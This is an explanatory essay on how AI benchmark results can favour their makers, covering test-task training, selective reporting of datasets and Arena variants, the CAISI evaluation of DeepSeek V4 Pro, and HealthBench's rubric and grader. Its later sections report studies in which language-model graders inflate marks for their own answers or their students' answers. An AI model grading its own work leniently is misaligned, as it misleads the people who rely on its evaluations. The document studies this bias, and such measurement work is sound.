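Developers of language models can also prepare for a benchmark during training. This is tuning on a larger scale, since they adjust billions of weights instead of a few settings. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this practice from training on the test's own questions, and they don't regard it as misconduct. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

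They compared 56 models on MMLU, the broad exam of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of newer training methods from that of more computing, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

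Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. They trained the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before the GSM8K test. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The models' ranks on GSM8K changed by 7.7 places on average, and one model moved 21 places.

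Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers gave the additional training to only some of the older models, they produced a gap similar to the one between the old and new models. The gap disappeared again when they gave all the models more of the same training.

They also changed the form of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the test measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without listing the options, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, removing the list of options made the advantage disappear. Practice at choosing from a list explains this pattern much better than memorising the questions does.

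The study compares newer models with older ones, so it doesn't measure whether benchmark authors' own systems have an advantage over their rivals. But a benchmark's maker knows the form of the tasks before anyone else and can produce similar ones for training. Keeping the test items out of the training data, as Amazon says it did with the data behind its internal tests, doesn't remove this advantage.

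Ordinary checks for leaked questions don't remove it either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for overlap between 1,535 training tasks for agents and 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. Such a search can find copies and close paraphrases, but an agent may still have practised the same kind of work many times. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and outsiders can't measure it without the data.

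Equal additional training requires enough suitable examples, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's private training data may be hard to match. An outsider also needs permission or access to train each model. The corrected score measures how well a model can perform after preparation for the task. Someone who plans to train a model for a particular job needs that score, while someone who will use the model as sold also needs the uncorrected one, provided the test resembles the intended use.

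## Choosing the tasks, metrics and runs that favour a system

A developer can tune every system with equal care and report scores accurately, yet still mislead readers by choosing which data sets, metrics, rival systems or runs to report. Outsiders can't detect this by rerunning the published tests.

### A favourable handful of data sets

Papers that introduce methods for forecasting series such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use typically report results on three to six data sets. To test how much the choice of data sets can favour a method, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods on a larger collection and then on smaller selections from it. With four data sets, six of the 13 methods came first on at least one selection, and ten reached the top three. With three data sets, seven came first on at least one selection, and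 12 reached the top three.

The neural network TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets, but a researcher could present it as the best method by choosing the right six. Using six data sets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%.

A method needs only one favourable selection of data sets to be included in these counts. They show what is possible, but not how often researchers pick data sets this way or whether they do so deliberately. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both accidental and deliberate selection.

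*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the same problem with a deliberately bad method. The archive is a public collection of data sets for classifying time series. Its makers compared series after deleting the first quarter of each one. Results on the whole archive confirm that this is a bad idea, but the method clearly beat the baseline on 20 data sets that they picked for the purpose. They also quote a real paper that used 48 of the 85 data sets then in the archive without explaining why, so readers can't tell whether the choice was innocent.

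### Settings, variants and rivals

Researchers can choose more than their data sets. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) used a failed idea of their own to show the combined effect of such choices. They had hoped to classify patients more accurately from gene activity by adding knowledge about which genes work together. This didn't reduce the error rate, so they set out to make it look as if it did.

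They first tried 12 settings, combining three ways of selecting genes with four numbers of genes, and kept the best setting for each data set. Next they tried ten variants of the method and kept the best. Finally, they applied the combination chosen on each data set to the other three. The last column shows the average error rate on each data set when using the combinations chosen on the other three.

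| Data set | Samples | Original method, best to worst setting | Best variant at best setting | Choices made on other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (leukaemia) | 72 | 2.8% to 17.0% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| CLL (leukaemia) | 22 | 15.9% to 27.4% | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Wang (breast cancer) | 286 | 37.5% to 40.9% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| Singh (prostate cancer) | 102 | 8.1% to 22.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% |

The choice of rivals could also make the new method look best. Even after this search, it lost to one standard method on the Golub data, by 0.4 percentage points, and to another on the Wang data, by 0.1 points. Leaving out one rival in each case would have put the new method first. On the CLL data it beat all five rivals, by 1.7 to 26.9 points, so a paper that reported only those results would have looked impressive.

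The CLL data set is also the smallest. Jelizarow and colleagues attribute the whole problem to small samples, because an error rate measured on 22 samples is imprecise and a search will pick combinations that did well by chance. Some of the rise in the last column may have a legitimate cause, since different data can need different settings. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, a later study of methods for grouping bacteria, found a similar drop, with a measure of how well groupings agreed about 20–30% lower on fresh data than on the data used for the search.

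Testing on fresh data corrects for the choice of settings and variants, but readers rarely learn how many the researchers tried. Researchers try variants one after another, often over several months, and may have forgotten the early ones by the time they write the paper.

Researchers who have no method of their own in a comparison face many of the same choices. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl and colleagues took a neutral study of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients and analysed its results in 288 defensible ways. These were all the combinations of nine selections from the study's 18 data sets, two measures of accuracy, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining results across data sets.

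Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 rankings, and another four came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, came third at best. Ten methods also came last or tied for last in at least one ranking.

Few researchers would try 288 analyses to help a method they favour, so the team also simulated someone who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option helps a given method most. Eight of the 13 methods still reached their best rank from the 288 analyses, and 11 needed no more than two changes to the original analysis.

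The choice of accuracy measure and data sets affected the rankings most. A researcher could defend using either of the two measures, though one depends only on whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk and the other also depends on whether its predicted probabilities are right.

This is a single example, and many of the methods performed almost equally well, so tiny differences in score could move a method several places. The rankings did show some consistency, since a method that used only clinical variables came first or second in about half of them. A reader who saw all 288 rankings would learn something about which methods are good, but a paper normally shows only one.

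### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose among versions of a system. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. Developers can test unreleased versions there under code names before deciding which one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked these tests from January to March 2025 and found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images.

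Like extra tuning trials, extra versions raise the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose the measured scores of N such versions follow a bell curve around the same average, with a standard error of σ. Then

expected best score = average + e(N) × σ

where e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The integral adds up the cases where one version scores x and the other N − 1 score lower. The table gives the result for two values of σ.

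| Versions tested | e(N) | Expected gain if σ is 5 points | Expected gain if σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |

Both values of σ are realistic. The larger one comes from Singh and colleagues, who submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. The smaller one fits the operators' own estimate, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, of a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Since e(50) is 2.25, that gain implies a σ of about 5.

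Four other models ranked between the two identical copies. LMArena correctly objects that the copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't really differ. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved above those four models without improving anything.

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less convincing. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. For ten equally good versions to produce a gain of 100 points, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 65 points, several times the uncertainty in the experiment with identical copies.

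Real versions also differ in quality, and the two sides disagree most about this. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of τ, the expected gain is e(N) × √(τ² + σ²), and luck accounts for a share of σ² / (τ² + σ²). When τ equals σ, half the gain is luck and the other half reflects real differences in quality. LMArena regards the real half as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. But testing selects the version that Arena's voters like best, which may be no better at anything else.

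Singh and colleagues also tested two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done well on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck. Meta went further with Llama 4 by customising the version it had on Arena to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from LMArena quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

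Private tests also give developers users' prompts, which they can train on. This is preparation more than selection, and the evidence for its effect on Arena itself is indirect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model rather than by live votes.

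Both sides have a stake. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests. They disclose this. LMArena, now called Arena, denies favouring large companies and says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Private testing was common. By late May 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

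Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many of these each developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal. Since 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has instead marked the score of a model that was tested anonymously and then released as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any that aren't already public.

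New votes remove the effect of luck from a version's score, because the developer didn't use them to choose that version. The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes in the score. If it does, an 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. New votes don't correct for a version's special appeal to Arena's voters, because the same kind of people cast them.

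### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. The clearest recent example is the evaluation CAISI published on 1 May 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

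CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop any after seeing the results. The table shows the nine it used, ordered by how far DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
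| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

To combine such results, CAISI fitted a statistical model in which each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ:

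probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then scored the models' capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On any given task, Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from the first three rows. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek's average score was slightly higher. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and the puzzles and the cybersecurity test are each the only benchmark listed for their subject. If CAISI weighted these nine benchmarks the same way, the first three rows made up half the total weight.

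The difference between two months and eight probably comes from the choice of benchmarks rather than from misreporting. CAISI ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's GPQA score. One matching score doesn't confirm all the others, but the three benchmarks with the largest gaps weren't in DeepSeek's report at all. This doesn't mean DeepSeek hid bad results, since it had no access to PortBench, for example. It may also have prepared its model for the kinds of task in well-known public benchmarks, which would widen the gap on unfamiliar ones.

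CAISI's choices are also open to question. It is a US government agency comparing American models with a Chinese competitor, and it built two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst. It keeps PortBench private and had not described it in detail when it published the evaluation, so outsiders couldn't check whether the tasks were fair. It also estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from only part of the test. Committing to benchmarks beforehand stops an evaluator from dropping inconvenient results, but not from choosing subjects in which one side is already known to be strong. The figure of two months is also CAISI's own reading of DeepSeek's report.

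Other facts weigh against the suspicion of bias. The largest gap was on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, and the cybersecurity tasks come from a platform at Arizona State University. Keeping tasks secret also prevents developers from training on them. And CAISI published some results that favoured DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found the model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks.

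A buyer can look at the benchmarks closest to their own needs without deciding which set is the right one. They would find DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as Opus 4.6 at answering mathematics and science questions, but well behind it at cybersecurity.

### What companies show and what they leave out

Companies can easily choose benchmarks that favour a new model because their announcements have few benchmarks in common. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers featured in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16.0%.

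Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and OpenAI alone featured ten of its own. Of the 36, 52.8% dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the collection. The practice seems to be growing, although a single year of announcements can't establish a trend.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. Their data fit that view but don't prove it. A benchmark may appear only once because it is new, or because it tests something few models can do. The researchers read announcements but not the longer technical reports, where companies may give more results. They also didn't compare the scores companies featured with those the companies left out, which a direct test of favourable selection would require.

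Nobody outside a company can make that comparison for a benchmark the company never released. Suppose a company builds five fair tests and runs its own system and an equally good rival on all of them. Each system is better at some kinds of task, so the gap between their scores varies from test to test. Assume the gaps are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. If the company publishes only the test where its system has the largest lead, the published lead will average about 7 points, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

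A lucky score on Arena tends to drop as new votes arrive, but this lead would remain in a rerun, and even on a new set of questions of the same kind, because the company's system really is better at those tasks. Readers would be mistaken only if they assumed that it was better at other tasks too. To correct for the selection, they would need to know about the four unpublished tests.

A company can favour its own system without intending to. If the system does badly on a draft benchmark, the benchmark looks faulty, so the team checks the questions, finds real problems and rewrites or abandons it. If the system wins, the team checks less carefully, although the draft may have just as many faults. Even when each decision is reasonable, the published benchmarks will tend to be ones the company's system does well on.

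This filter also affects how much to rely on Amazon's internal tests, on which Ergo beat every other model with downloadable weights. Ergo's wins on all three tests would be fairly strong evidence if Amazon had built only those three, but much weaker evidence if it had chosen them from a dozen.

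## Questions, rubrics and graders that favour their maker's model

Many tests of language models have no answer key. A parent's question about a child's fever has many good answers, so a medical test's makers write a rubric, a list of points that earn or lose marks. A second language model, the grader, usually does the marking, because doctors would take too long to read thousands of answers.

A test like this can favour its makers' own system if the questions suit it, if the rubric rewards habits the makers also trained into it, or if the grader marks its answers generously. Tuning every system equally and reporting every run would not remove any of these biases. In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, each model both wrote the passages and marked the translations, so its self-bias could have come from either task. To separate the sources of bias, researchers need to change one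 and keep the others fixed.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, uses a rubric and a grader. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately probing models for weaknesses, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Doctors wrote the 48,562 marking criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and following instructions.

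GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Every criterion carries points, which the grader doesn't see, and some of the points are negative. The score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose an answer earns 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking the child's age, but loses 4 for recommending a dose without knowing the child's weight. An answer that advises urgent care and recommends a dose, without asking the child's age or knowing their weight, scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 12.5%. If the grader overlooks the dose, the score rises to 62.5%.

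OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agree with each other, The Decoder reports. But GPT-4.1 scored only slightly higher than rival graders on HealthBench's own check of graders, with 0.709 against 0.693 for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 0.681 for a large Qwen model, according to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025).

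A grader can agree well with doctors and still favour one system. Suppose doctors think two systems each meet 60 of 100 criteria, and the grader gets 20 verdicts wrong for each. For system A, the grader wrongly passes 14 criteria and wrongly fails 6, so A scores 68. For system B, it wrongly passes 6 and wrongly fails 14, so B scores 52. The grader agrees with the doctors 80% of the time on both systems, yet it has created a 16-point gap.

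### OpenAI's models and their rivals on HealthBench

OpenAI's best model led the early HealthBench results. OpenAI reported 59.8% for o3, in a chart that included no rivals, while the published score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 52%. But GPT-4.1, the grader, had a published score of only 48%, so it had rated a Google model above itself. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave 34.5 to Baichuan-M2, a Chinese model, and 13.2 to itself. These scores probably come from HealthBench's hard subset, on which OpenAI had published 16% for GPT-4.1.

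By 2026, OpenAI's lead had gone on at least one part of HealthBench. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. They first confirmed that their software reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-4.1 on the hard subset. Three models from different companies then graded every answer: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 averaged 62.7%, GPT-5.5 62.4% and Claude Opus 5 62.0%, a statistical tie. Kimi came first with every grader, including GPT-4.1.

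The study also provides a direct check on whether GPT-4.1 favoured itself. Its marks for the 20 models were on average 3.2 points below the three graders' average. If it favoured itself, the mark it gave itself should be less than 3.2 points below the three graders' average mark for GPT-4.1.

| Model marked | Average of three graders | GPT-4.1's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.2 | 48.3 | −2.9 |
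| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.7 | 49.9 | −2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.7 | 60.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.6 | 12.5 | −5.1 |

Flathers and colleagues found no clear self-preference in any of the three graders after correcting for strictness. GPT-4.1 treated its own output almost exactly as it treated output from the Google and Moonshot models. The researchers call their evidence on graders suggestive because it covers only three graders and one medical specialty.

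### Does the rubric favour OpenAI's models?

Replacing the grader can't answer this, because all three graders applied the same criteria. Suppose one company thinks a medical assistant should give full advice with caveats, another thinks it should ask a question first, and each trains its model accordingly. A doctor could defend either approach. Criteria that reward full advice will put the first company's model ahead, even if doctors wrote them honestly and the graders apply them correctly. OpenAI ran the HealthBench project and trains its own models, so the same view of a good answer could have shaped both the criteria and the models.

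To test this, a second group of doctors with no connection to OpenAI could write new criteria for the same conversations. The same grader would then mark the same stored answers against both sets:

rubric advantage = OpenAI's lead under its own rubric − its lead under the new rubric

If OpenAI's model led a rival by 8 points under the original criteria and by 2 under the new ones, the rubric advantage would be 6 points. The new doctors would have preferences too, so several groups of doctors would be better than one. Doctors could also choose between unlabelled answers without any criteria, which would show whether the rubric's ranking matches their overall judgement.

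No study appears to have done either for HealthBench. Flathers and colleagues have released the models' answers, so doctors could do it for the mental-health conversations without rerunning any model. At HealthBench's average of almost ten criteria per conversation, each group would have to write about 6,000 in total.

The 2026 rankings show that any gain OpenAI's models got from the rubric wasn't large enough to keep them clearly ahead on mental health. The rankings don't settle whether the rubric favours them, because OpenAI's models could gain several points from it and still only tie if they would otherwise be behind.

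### Graders that mark their own answers

A high score for a grader's own answers is poor evidence of self-preference. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 28.8%, while GPT-4.1 gave the same answers 14.7%. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* attributes the difference to weaker graders making mistakes that raise scores. Qwen3-32B might have inflated other models' scores just as much.

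Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations by looking only at criteria that an answer had failed. Twelve models both wrote and graded answers. The researchers divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed failed criteria in its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

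A program could check whether responses were correct on IFEval (simple instructions, such as avoiding commas) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems with automatic tests). HealthBench has no such check, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models instead. The table shows seven of the twelve graders.

| Grader | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
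| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming given that it got 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench right. For instance, if it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 10% of its own. Misunderstood problems, as well as self-preference, could raise the ratio, since a model that misunderstands a problem will write faulty code and may then approve it for the same reason. On IFEval, where misunderstanding is less likely, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

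On HealthBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 and both Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. After correcting for each grader's general strictness, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 added 4.6 points to its own score and Gemma 3 4B added 10.9. Self-preference was stronger for criteria with negative points, like the careless dose in the example above, and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals.

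In OpenAI's official setup, a model rarely grades itself, because GPT-4.1 mostly grades newer OpenAI models and their rivals. How the study's two OpenAI models graded each other is therefore more relevant than how they graded themselves. After the same correction, GPT-5 lowered GPT-oss-120B's score by 1.5 points and GPT-oss-120B lowered GPT-5's by 2.0, so neither favoured the other.

### Why studies of self-preference disagree

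Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found self-criticism about as often as self-preference. They had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the models' answers to 100 everyday requests, then paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time.

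The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

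By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models it tested favoured their own answers. The models, which were newer, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each ranked all eight unlabelled answers from best to worst. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. Its average rank from all eight graders was 4.30. Together, these figures imply that the other seven graders ranked Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7. If Sol were the only grader, it would therefore move from the middle of the table to near the top.

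Raw scores would have hidden some of this bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. The bias appeared even though the models' names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the five marking criteria made little difference on a sample of 100 questions, where the bias was 1.26 places.

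Both studies compare a grader's judgements with those of other models, which may explain much of why the studies disagree. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a model that seems to grade itself harshly may have detected faults that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini missed. Human experts agreed with the study's sorting of pairs into equal and unequal in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their review by doctors, so a grader that disagrees with the other seven could sometimes be right.

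The two studies also tested different models. None of the 20 models came from OpenAI, whose recent models have shown self-preference most consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had the two largest biases among the eight graders, and GPT-5 had the highest ratio on both LiveCodeBench and HealthBench.

GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers when grading. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models answer. The same four models then judged whether each answer recognised that information was missing. Allowing for general leniency, GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points more likely to approve its own answers, enough to change which model looked most cautious. Across all four graders, the p-value for self-preference was 0.04, the lowest this test could give, because there are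 only 24 ways to match four graders with four models.

In that study, the four graders approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. The clinicians differed from each other as much as the graders did, so their judgments did not provide a firm standard.

Among OpenAI's graders, only GPT-4.1 showed no clear self-preference on the mental-health conversations. If OpenAI replaced it as HealthBench's grader with one of its newer models, the benchmark could acquire a bias it doesn't seem to have now.

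### Graders that favour models trained on their answers

A grader can also favour a model trained on the grader's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against each other.

Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers, averaged over both copies. If each copy wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The score was 23.6% for the copies taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38% in an even contest, but close to zero for those taught by GPT-4o and Llama.

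The bias weakened as the grader became less closely related to the teacher:

| Grader's relation to the teacher | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Graders could not reliably identify their own students' answers. Style seems to matter more than recognition. In a later version of the experiment, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content.

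On HealthBench, such leakage could also help OpenAI's competitors, because the grader might favour a rival trained on GPT-4.1's answers as much as it favours an OpenAI model. The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues examined only three student models on one leaderboard, where a GPT-4 grader ranked them an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on another leaderboard.

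A developer can also use a grader's marks as the reward in training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes models trained this way with different graders, then tested on HealthBench. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash, marked the same saved answers.

| Grader used in training | GPT-4o-mini's mark | GLM's mark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
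| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 0.7 |

RaRE's developers used GPT-4o-mini both in training and in the test, so they also ran the test with GLM as grader. GLM gave every model lower scores, but the models trained with GPT graders lost about 3 points more on average than the other three. With only five models, part of that difference could be chance. RaRE lost 0.9 points and stayed in first place, which makes its win more convincing.

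### Questions written by a contestant

Isolating the effect of the questions requires a test whose marking involves no judgement, such as *SemVerBench*. A typical item asks whether version 1.0.5 of a program satisfies the requirement ">1". The answer is no in systems where ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 items, and another 60 came from official test suites. The developers discarded the models' proposed answers and kept an item only if two independent programs agreed on the answer.

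The lack of a significant own-vendor advantage in *SemVerBench* is weak evidence, because the test could easily have missed one. With 60 own items, 120 items from other vendors and accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/60 + 1/120)) = 0.072, or about 7 points

A gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, to be significant.

| True advantage on own items | Chance that the test finds it significant |
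|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% |
| 10 points | 28% |
| 15 points | 54% |
| 20 points | 79% |

The models' actual accuracy was nearer 80%, which lowers the standard error only to about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage at 70% accuracy, a test would need about 1,000 of a model's own items and 2,000 others.

Gemini's significantly lower accuracy on its own items could be due to chance, since six independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme (p = 0.02) about one time in nine. The other explanation is that Gemini's items are hard for every model, which we can check by averaging the results by vendor.

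| Vendor | Own items | Other vendors' items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (two models) | 87.2% | 84.3% | +2.9 |
| GPT (three models) | 81.5% | 73.8% | +7.7 |
| Gemini (one model) | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

If Gemini's items are hard, they lower Gemini's score on its own items. They also make up half of the "other" items for Claude and GPT, so they shift those vendors' gaps in the opposite direction. These effects cancel in the average of the three gaps, which is −1.1 points. That average estimates the home advantage if it is the same for every vendor. By this calculation, Gemini's items were about 8.5 points harder than the average of the three sets and, allowing for that, Gemini had almost no disadvantage on them. The estimate has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so a modest advantage or disadvantage is still possible.

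*BenchBench* found a similar result with many more responses. On its English computer-science questions, the largest advantage any of the eight model families had on its own questions was 2.6 points. Qwen3 did 3.1 points worse on its own questions, and Claude did 9.1 points worse. The average gap was −0.6 points.

Difficulty again explains part of the pattern. The two families that did worse on their own questions, Qwen3 and Claude, wrote the two hardest sets. Across all the models tested, 84.6% of answers to Qwen3's questions and 85.7% of answers to Claude's were correct, compared with 88% to 91% on the other six sets. Difficulty accounts for all of Qwen3's deficit but only about 3 points of Claude's 9-point deficit.

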